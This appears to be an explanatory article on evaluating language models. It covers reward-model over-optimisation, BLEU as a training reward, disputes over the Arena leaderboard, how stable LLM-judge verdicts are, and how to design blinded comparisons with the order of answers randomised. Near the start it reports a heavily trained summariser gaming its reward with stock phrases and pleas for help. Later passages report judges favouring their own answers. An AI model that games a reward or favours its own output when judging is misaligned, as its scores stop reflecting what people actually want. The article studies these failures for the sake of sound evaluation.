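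For a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a broken fridge, one of the most heavily trained summarisers wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its other summaries used many of the same phrases, whatever the post was about. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist, but readers would not have chosen them.

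The reward model was trained on human judgments of ordinary summaries, which included no text like this. Training can also amplify small errors in a reward model. In a separate test, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model usually gave a good summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, not requests for advice. A similar bias may explain why the heavily trained summariser kept producing pleas for help.

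### Later work on the turning point

Researchers now call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the substitute reward lowers the true one. Finding where that range begins takes many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised outputs against those models while tracking the gold score. Over-optimisation occurred with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

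For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the gain in the gold score:

gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from where they began. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero when d is e times that value, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the original.

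Some newer methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d did too, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

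These two studies used a model to measure quality, the gold reward model in one and GPT-4 in the other. They are good evidence that a score can diverge from the standard it was trained to predict, but they don't show when in training people would start to like the outputs less. A developer can't detect that point from the reward, because it keeps rising. Detecting it takes fresh human judgements, or at least a different measure, during training.

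### BLEU as a reward

Gehrmann recounts that researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarisation models on overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, and sometimes got disfluent text that scored well. After those results, it was surprising that *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) successfully used BLEU to train models to follow open-ended instructions.

They first tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a human vote. Other language models wrote the references. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the voter's choice 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%.

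Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. One reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers.

BLEU can reward correct facts and a suitable format when the reference contains them. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The model that wrote the reference supplied the correct figure, 6.1 billion, under a heading for each language. The better answer contained the same figure and labelled the two languages, so it shared more n-grams with the reference. BLEU could therefore favour it without checking the figure.

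For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest. People had written 45% of the references in the larger set, and language models had written the rest. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, made those with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

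| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

(The Llama model had already had some training on the 50,000 prompts.)

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU as the reward produced most of the gain that training with the reward model did, while random rewards produced almost none. Training with BLEU also worked better than direct imitation of the same references for both Qwen models, though not for Llama. According to an automatic fact-checking score, the larger Qwen model's answers were more factual after BLEU training than after reward-model training on two of three question sets, and about equally factual on the third.

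The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. The second preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. Because the 52.5% includes ties, that annotator may have preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU version.

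This is still the best counterexample to the view that overlap scores are useless for open-ended tasks. But the result depended on strong references of about the right length, and BLEU did poorly on maths and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different. Training also made only one pass through the 5,000 prompts, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether longer training would produce a turning point like the one in the summarisation experiment.

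### Other ways to train with references

Later work often keeps the reference but checks something other than n-grams. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model turns each reference for an open-ended instruction into content and style requirements that a program can check. The researchers drop an example if its reference scores below 0.7 on both content and style, a sensible precaution against bad references.

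A reward can also be too strict to learn from. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) trained models to answer questions about audio recordings. Under exact match, "The child is in a quiet indoor room" scores zero if the reference is "Quiet indoor room". If all eight answers to a question score zero, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. To avoid this, the paper accepted any answer that contained the reference, but this rule could also reward an answer that lists several places, including the right one.

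Tasks without a checkable answer can also be scored with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies one by one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones beat either reward alone. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division for a model that handles images and text. A language model checks answers against references where they exist, and learned preference models score the other outputs.

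### Llama 4 on Arena

Human votes can become a target too. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published over 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to its leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, although many of the score gaps were small.

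heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name and that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

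The score of 1417 was not valid for the downloadable model. It is harder to say whether it overstated the experimental version's quality, because voters did prefer that version's answers. To show over-optimisation, someone would have to compare the two versions on accuracy or usefulness as well as on votes.

### Private testing and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper argues that only a few companies could test many variants and publish just the best score. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

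A company that picks the best of many variants may gain from luck or from finding one that voters like more. To measure luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Arena replied, correctly, that this was ordinary statistical noise, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from it.

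The paper and Arena disagree more about the size of the benefit. The paper gives two figures for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ. In its own simulation, Arena found a gain from luck of about 11 points after 50 tests of identical models with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives about 14 points if the opponents are equally strong. Fresh votes after release would shrink the error further.

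Arena's estimate seems more credible for the effect of luck alone, but it leaves out real differences between variants. When the researchers submitted two versions of another model, they scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is less likely to be chance. Arena considers choosing the better version legitimate. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that helping models optimise for people's preferences is "a positive thing". That defence is reasonable if Arena presents the leaderboard only as a measure of what its voters like, but weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general quality.

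Access to private testing is also in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the testing policy undisclosed and found no private models from academic labs. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024, lets any developer submit variants if there is capacity, and had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. The paper recommended publishing every private score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept its main claims when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

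The paper's training experiment comes closest to testing whether gains on Arena carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena battles. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% for the same three models.

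Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how the models would do with Arena's voters. A flat MMLU result doesn't prove that the model learned only Arena's peculiarities, because better chat answers need not raise an exam score. In a better test, people would compare the three models' answers to open-ended requests from outside Arena, and experts would check those answers for errors.

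## Repeat-run studies: does a frozen evaluator give the same answer twice?

BLEU and ROUGE involve no random choices, so the same program with the same settings always gives the same text the same score. But research groups often use different programs or settings, so identical text can get different scores. An LLM judge may give two different verdicts on the same pair of answers even when nothing has changed.

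### Overlap scores depend on software settings

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found that commonly used settings gave BLEU scores up to 1.8 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100, a gap that a reader could easily mistake for a sign of a better translation system. The main cause was that teams split and cleaned up the reference text differently before counting matches.

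Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes plain text, splits it into words in a standard way and prints a signature next to the score. A typical signature is "nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0". It records that the program used one reference, distinguished capital from small letters, split the text with the 13a tokeniser, and smoothed zero counts by exponential decay.

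These settings can change a score a lot. In an example from the program's documentation, one set of Japanese translations scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese, because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. SacreBLEU's default smoothing gives the false sentence "the drug did reduce mortality" a score of 0.41, between the results of the two methods described earlier.

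ROUGE has had worse software problems. For *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed over two thousand papers that reported ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores, and Grusky concluded that thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages whose defects produce incorrect scores. Because papers rarely name their software, readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong.

Two packages can give different scores even when neither has a defect. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, found that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points. Only one of the packages reduced words to their stems by default, so that "reduced" would match "reduces". According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), widely used code returns zero for ROUGE-2 if either text has fewer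 than two words, and for BLEU if either has fewer than four, so the answer "Paris" would always score zero against the reference "Paris".

Papers vary in how fully they report the way they computed their scores. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls Post's program the gold standard for published BLEU scores, and some papers report its settings fully. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), for example, gives the version number, the maximum n-gram length and the smoothing method. But *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of papers from two conferences, found that authors named the software library for only 34.2% of metrics at one conference and 42.6% at the other. Without that information, nobody should compare scores across papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) found that translation researchers often did so, using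 scores copied from earlier work.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

An LLM judge's verdicts can vary between runs of the same version, between versions of the same model, and between different models. Freezing the evaluator prevents version changes, but its verdicts can still differ between runs, and another judge might not reach the same verdict.

Researchers usually try to prevent variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. Temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output.

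Computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The judge then continues its explanation from a different word and may reach a different verdict.

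Cloud services can cause such differences. They process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers. Some models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and that routing can depend on the other requests in the batch. A provider may also run the same request on different hardware on different days. Ayyagari offers these as likely explanations for unstable verdicts but could not see inside the service and did not test them.

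### Ten runs of four judges

Ayyagari's study, published in September 2026, measured how often judges change their verdicts when they evaluate the same answers repeatedly. Ayyagari, who works at Google, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) as judges, all running on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. Ten models answered the prompts in Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench once, and each judge evaluated the stored answers ten times, so any change had to come from the judge or the system running it. The full test produced about half a million verdicts and ratings and cost roughly $5,000.

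The judges had to return each verdict in a fixed format. In a pilot that allowed free text, about 24% of Gemini's replies hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, so a program could not extract one.

Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict differs, averaged over all comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if a judge picks one answer seven times and the other three times, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, a rate of 47%. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a flip. On MT-Bench, a flip means a change in which of two models has the higher rating, or in whether they tie.

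| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so the overall disagreement rate was about 5%. The four judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that varied between runs. On those comparisons, their disagreement rates were similar, from 34% to 40%.

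Haiku may be less steady than its few flips suggest, because Ayyagari did not stop the cloud service from saving replies and returning them when the same request arrived again. The flips show that the service did not reuse every reply, but it may have reused some. Gemini's rate also depends on its settings. Ayyagari gave it the smallest reasoning allowance the platform accepted, and a larger one might make its verdicts more or less stable.

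### What the flips did to the rankings

Most of the flips cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini ranked the same models in its top one, top three and top five in every run of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. No tested model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it under any judge.

A very low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because models that are nearly tied can still change places. On AlpacaEval, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick an average win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least a third of the pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

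A second source of uncertainty is the choice of prompts, since another 500 prompts of the same kind would give somewhat different win rates. To measure both together, Ayyagari simulated 20,000 new versions of each benchmark. Each simulation drew prompts at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and used one of the ten verdicts for each. Ayyagari counted two neighbours in the ranking as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations.

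With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbours on Arena-Hard were indistinguishable, as were 4 of 9 on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari then repeated the simulation with only one source of uncertainty at a time:

| Indistinguishable neighbours, Gemini as judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompts vary | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Only the judge's runs vary | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Both vary | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

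A perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many places undecided. Across the judges and benchmarks tested, variation between runs made one more pair of models indistinguishable in only one of seven cases. The counts depend on these ten models, and a set with wider gaps in quality would have fewer near-ties.

By a rough calculation, the choice of prompts affects a model's win rate more than rerunning the evaluator does. If 5% of verdicts on 500 prompts flip between runs, and every flip is between a win and a loss, the win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from run to run. Drawing a new sample of 500 prompts adds variation with a standard deviation of about 2 points if the win rate is near 50%.

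Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of the judge for any published score. Five runs measure the judge's stability well but add little precision to the ranking. In the same calculation, averaging five runs on 500 prompts reduces the total standard error from about 2.2 points to 2.1. Judging 2,500 different prompts once each would take the same number of verdicts and reduce it to 1.0. This would make the ranking much more precise, but it would cost more because the tested models would have to answer the extra prompts.

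### New versions and different judges

Replacing a judge with its next version changed the model rankings more than rerunning it did. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard in opposite orders, while two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs on average. Average MT-Bench ratings fell from 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A developer whose judge changed version without notice could see scores drop by about 0.7 points and wrongly conclude that the tested models had become worse.

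Different judge models disagreed more, as they did in Han and Kim's comparison with human votes. On Arena-Hard, Gemini ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs differently from Sonnet 4.5 and about 13 differently from Sonnet 4.6. Some of that disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, since judges may differ in how they treat an unfinished answer. The rankings were closer on AlpacaEval, where few answers reached the limit.

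Ayyagari also checked 15 results that a reader might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Most of these expectations came from how companies position their models or from public leaderboards, and two were Ayyagari's guesses. Twelve results held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The table shows the other seven, with the number of runs out of ten in which each judge produced the expected order.

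| Expected order | Gemini | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Haiku 4.5 (Arena-Hard) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 (Arena-Hard) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B (Arena-Hard) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite (AlpacaEval) | 10 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B (AlpacaEval) | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
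| Qwen3-235B above Qwen3-Next-80B (AlpacaEval) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B (AlpacaEval) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The drop from twelve to eight overstates the instability a little, because the test is strict and each added judge can only lower the count. If an expectation only has to hold in most of a judge's ten runs, ten of the 15 expectations hold for every judge. The expectations may also be wrong. In the last row, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote answers 43% shorter than its rival's, and after a correction for length, the winner depended on the judge and the method.

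In the third row, Gemini ranked its own company's model first in all ten runs, while the three Claude judges ranked the other model first in all of theirs. Self-preference or the unfinished answers could explain this. Either way, rerunning only one of these judges would not show a developer that others disagreed.

### Why another study found a higher flip rate

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reported a mean flip rate of 13.6%, well above most of Ayyagari's figures. The June 2026 study used two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, as judges, and gave each 50 chances to compare two answers to each of 29 questions. The two studies differ in several ways:

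| | Ayyagari | Yagubyan |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 1 in the main test |
| Answers | Ten models of varied strength, each against a baseline | Two answers of similar quality |
| Order of answers | Baseline always first | Random |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs of runs that disagree | Share of runs outside the most common verdict |

The gap is larger than it looks because the two flip rates are defined differently. If a judge splits 7 to 3, Yagubyan's flip rate is 30% and Ayyagari's is 47%. When verdicts split only two ways, Ayyagari's rate is always between one and two times Yagubyan's, so Yagubyan's 13.6% would be between 14% and 27% on Ayyagari's measure.

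Temperature explains much of the difference. At temperature zero, Yagubyan's rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, or about 3% to 6% and 8% to 16% on the other measure. Those ranges overlap with the rates for Gemini and Sonnet. The closely matched answers probably explain much of the rest. Both sets of answers averaged over 9 out of 10 when the judges rated them separately, so most of the comparisons were close ones, the kind on which judges change their verdicts between runs.

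Random answer order may also have added flips, because a judge that always chose the answer shown first would change its choice whenever the order changed. The results don't separate this effect from random variation. GPT-4o mini favoured "response A" on 21 of 29 questions. The paper calls this position bias, but it also uses "A" for the answers GPT-4o mini wrote, so the judge may have preferred its own answers.

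Flip rates also differed widely between questions. Yagubyan grouped the questions by flip rate, so some gap was inevitable, but the fourteen more stable questions averaged 2.9% and the other fifteen 23.6%. Coding, writing and reasoning were the least stable. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time. Yagubyan calls verdicts outside that 50-run majority "incorrect", but nobody checked the answers independently, so the majority shows only what the judge usually prefers.

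The majority verdict also differed in 5 of 20 cases between two prompts that meant the same thing. Each case had only 20 runs per prompt, so some close majorities may have changed by chance.

### Retired judges and open weights

A developer can freeze a commercial judge only while its provider keeps that version available. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older version during the study. Anyone using the older version there would then have needed a different judge to score a new model's answers, and the Sonnet results show that even the next version of the same judge may use a different scale.

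Stored verdicts solve part of this problem. The analysis scripts for *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of judge-based evaluation, use saved model outputs and verdicts, so they run without calling a judge again. But the public release leaves out the raw outputs and individual scores, so outsiders can read the summary tables but can't recalculate them. Even a complete archive would only let others check the old results, because getting a verdict on a new answer would still require a judge.

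Open weights offer better protection, because a team that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer drops it. The team can also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model name a cloud service reports is only the provider's claim. The paper defines a judge as the combination of the model file, the chat template, the grading instructions, the decoding settings, the verdict parser and the software that runs the model, so changing any of these makes it a different judge.

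On its own hardware, a team can also control which requests go into each batch and keep the processors and software the same. In principle this should remove the causes that Ayyagari suspects, though the team would need repeat runs to confirm it. These controls don't correct a judge's biases, and a second laboratory with different processors might still get slightly different rounding and a few different verdicts.

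### Repeating the same mistake

Usami and colleagues tested three openly available judges at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same list of requirements in different words, so the right verdict was a tie, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B never declared a tie, and it chose the same position in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position on 32 pairs and the same answer on another 27.

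The Llama judge called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers that contained ordinary text. But when both answers were empty, it named a winner in all 40 runs of the same prompt. All 40 of those verdicts were wrong, even though they were perfectly consistent by the usual test of repeatability.

Freezing a poor prompt likewise preserves its faults. On 102 further tasks, Qwen2.5-32B picked the answer the dataset marked as better 82% of the time with a neutral prompt and 59% with a stricter one, counting ties as misses. With both prompts, it correctly judged every pair of identical answers a tie, so that check alone would not have shown which prompt was worse.

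Repeat runs can also miss position bias if the order of the answers never changes. In Ayyagari's main test, the baseline answer always came first. If a judge favoured the first answer, all ten runs would understate the tested models' win rates, and the flip rate could still be close to zero. Ayyagari swapped the order in a pilot on 80 prompts, and the same model won in both orders with both judges. But the two models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, so the pilot may have included few of the close pairs on which order matters most.

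## How to run a blinded, order-randomised comparison

Suppose a newspaper uses one program, A, to summarise its articles and is considering another, B. It has 600 recent articles, an editor's summary of each, and an LLM judge. To compare the programs fairly, it has to keep their names, the order in which their summaries appear and later changes to the plan from affecting the result. It also has to check the judge's decisions against people's.

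### Fix the plan before seeing any verdicts

The newspaper should write down its hypothesis, sample, prompt, tie rule and statistical test before it asks for any verdicts, because people who have seen the results can usually find a reason to leave out an awkward judge, prompt or group of articles. It should also write down in advance how large a lead would justify switching to B and how many extra factual errors would rule B out.

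Han and Kim also recorded a hash of their preregistered plan and code, so that any later change would be detectable. They tried out the procedure on 1,000 separate battles, so adjustments during the trial could not make the final figures look better. After finalising the plan, they still made two changes. They dropped a judge and, having already seen three judges' results, changed how a majority vote among the judges treats ties and missing verdicts. Because they disclosed both changes, readers can check that no hypothesis depended on the majority vote.

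### Freeze the judge and test it

The newspaper then freezes the whole judge configuration, from the model version to the serving software. It should also generate each summary once and store it, so that a rerun compares the same texts.

A short trial can show whether the frozen judge is usable. Usami and colleagues excluded any judge with more than 1% invalid verdicts. They also checked whether judges called identical answers a tie and picked the better of two different ones. On 485 tasks, one judge met the targets for both checks overall, but it picked the better answer in only 58 of the 154 tasks (38%) that tested exact instruction-following. The newspaper should therefore run its trial on news summaries rather than a general test set.

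One way to test a judge is to plant an error in a good summary, such as a wrong number, and see whether the judge prefers the original. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with research ideas. In its benchmark, Lit2Test, four models each propose a small experiment based on four related papers, and a judge compares the proposals in pairs. When the researchers put an obvious defect in one part of a proposal, the judge chose the intact version in all 40 comparisons for each of three kinds of defect. It was less consistent with subtle defects. The judge always called a tie when an edit changed only the wording, so it was not simply penalising edited text.

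### Hide the names and choose an outside judge

A label can change a judge's verdict even when quality doesn't differ. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two summaries by the same language model, but labelled one as an LLM's work and the other as a traditional system's. The labels moved up to 71% of a judge's verdicts towards the side the labels favoured with one prompting method, but almost none with another. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most often gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who had produced it.

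The newspaper should replace names with neutral codes and remove other clues to each text's source. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that file names alone introduced a small but detectable bias, and it recommends scrambling all metadata. It also warns that a model's habitual word choices and sentence rhythm are harder to remove.

Those traces may explain why blinding had so little effect on self-preference in a medical test. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a high rank for a good answer would not count as bias. All eight judges favoured their own answers,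 by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names reduced this preference by about a tenth of a place.

Hiding the systems' names removes the effect of the label, but the judge may still prefer a familiar style or way of reasoning. Using a judge from a different developer than the tested systems protects better against self-preference. In Lit2Test, the judge was a Gemini model and none of the four competitors came from Google. A second judge from yet another model family produced the same ranking, though this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

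### Show both orders

Let p be the chance that B's summary wins when order has no effect, and suppose that appearing first adds b to a summary's chance of winning. Then B's chances are:

B shown first: p + b

B shown second: p − b

Average: [(p + b) + (p − b)] / 2 = p

The second line has a minus sign because A is now first, and any advantage A gets from that lowers B's win rate. If p is 55% and b is 10 percentage points, B wins 65% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second. A newspaper that always put B second would wrongly conclude that A was better.

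Choosing the order at random for each article also gives p on average, and needs half as many verdicts as judging both orders. *JP-TL-Bench* does this with a fixed random seed, so anyone can reproduce the orders. Judging both orders, however, shows which verdicts depend on position. In Lit2Test, 250 of the 1,200 pairs had no stable winner, because the winner changed with the order or the judge called a tie in at least one order.

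The cancellation is exact only if position adds the same amount to the probability in both orders. It may instead add a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in a Bradley–Terry model with a position term. Suppose B's advantage in quality is worth 0.5 in log-odds and being first is worth 1:

| | Log-odds that B wins | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| B shown first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B shown second | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
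| Average of the two chances | | 0.60 |
| No order effect | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The average probability is 0.60, not 0.62, because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. An order effect of this kind always pulls the average towards 50% but never past it, so the better summary still comes out ahead. This pull can distort a comparison between two win rates if order matters more in one than in the other. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which converts to the correct probability of 0.62.

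The same curve causes a larger problem when researchers average over items of varied quality. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) studied judges that read 30 research proposals in one prompt and accept or reject each. This task differs from pairwise comparison, but the judges' decisions also depended on order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

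Shuffling the proposals and averaging the verdicts worked well for finding the best proposal if it was clearly ahead, but could fail when comparing two groups. In a simulation, the groups had the same average quality in log-odds, but quality varied more in one of them. A test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 18.1% with 30 shuffled batches and 54.9% with 150. More verdicts made the wrong conclusion more likely because they reduced the random error but not the bias.

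For example, suppose one summariser has log-odds of 1 against A on every article, and another has −1 on half of the articles and 3 on the rest. Both average 1, but the first wins 73% of the time and the second 61%. Li and Ding define quality by average log-odds, so they would call the two equally good. The newspaper might reasonably disagree, because it cares how often readers get the better summary. The plan should specify whether the comparison is meant to estimate average log-odds or win rate.

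### Decide what to do with ties and conflicts

If the newspaper decides how to count ties after seeing the verdicts, it can pick the rule that favours its preferred program. Han and Kim's rule counts a conflict between the two orders as a tie. Suppose B wins in both orders on 318 articles, A wins in both orders on 162, and the other 120 end in a tie or a conflict. Counting each of those 120 as half a win for B gives it a win rate of 63%, while leaving them out gives 66%.

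Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of their main ranking and reported them separately. When they scored all these pairs as ties, the order of the four models did not change. Even when they assigned the unstable pairs in the least favourable way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, although the order within the top two and within the bottom two could change.

The plan also needs a rule for empty translations and for comparisons the judge refuses to make. *JP-TL-Bench* counts an empty translation as a loss and drops a refused comparison. Dropping it is sensible, since the refusal may have nothing to do with either translation. But if the newspaper's judge refuses mostly on crime stories, the comparison will underrepresent them, so the results should include the number and type of dropped articles.

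### Plan the number of comparisons

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of untied comparisons. With 500 untied comparisons, the margin is about 4.4 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 53% is compatible with no difference.

A study needs more comparisons to detect a smaller difference. The table shows roughly how many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

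| True win rate | Untied comparisons | Articles, if 20% end in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| 55% | 780 | 980 |
| 60% | 190 | 240 |
| 65% | 85 | 110 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a lower figure, 617, for a 55% win rate because they used a one-sided test, checking only whether one named system is better. The newspaper also wants to know if B is worse, so it needs the two-sided figure. Its 600 articles would leave about 480 untied comparisons, enough to detect a win rate of about 56% but not 52%.

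Judging 500 articles in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each article are not independent because they compare the same two summaries. If B's summary is plainly better, it will probably win both times. Treating all 1,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error from 4.4 points to 3.1.

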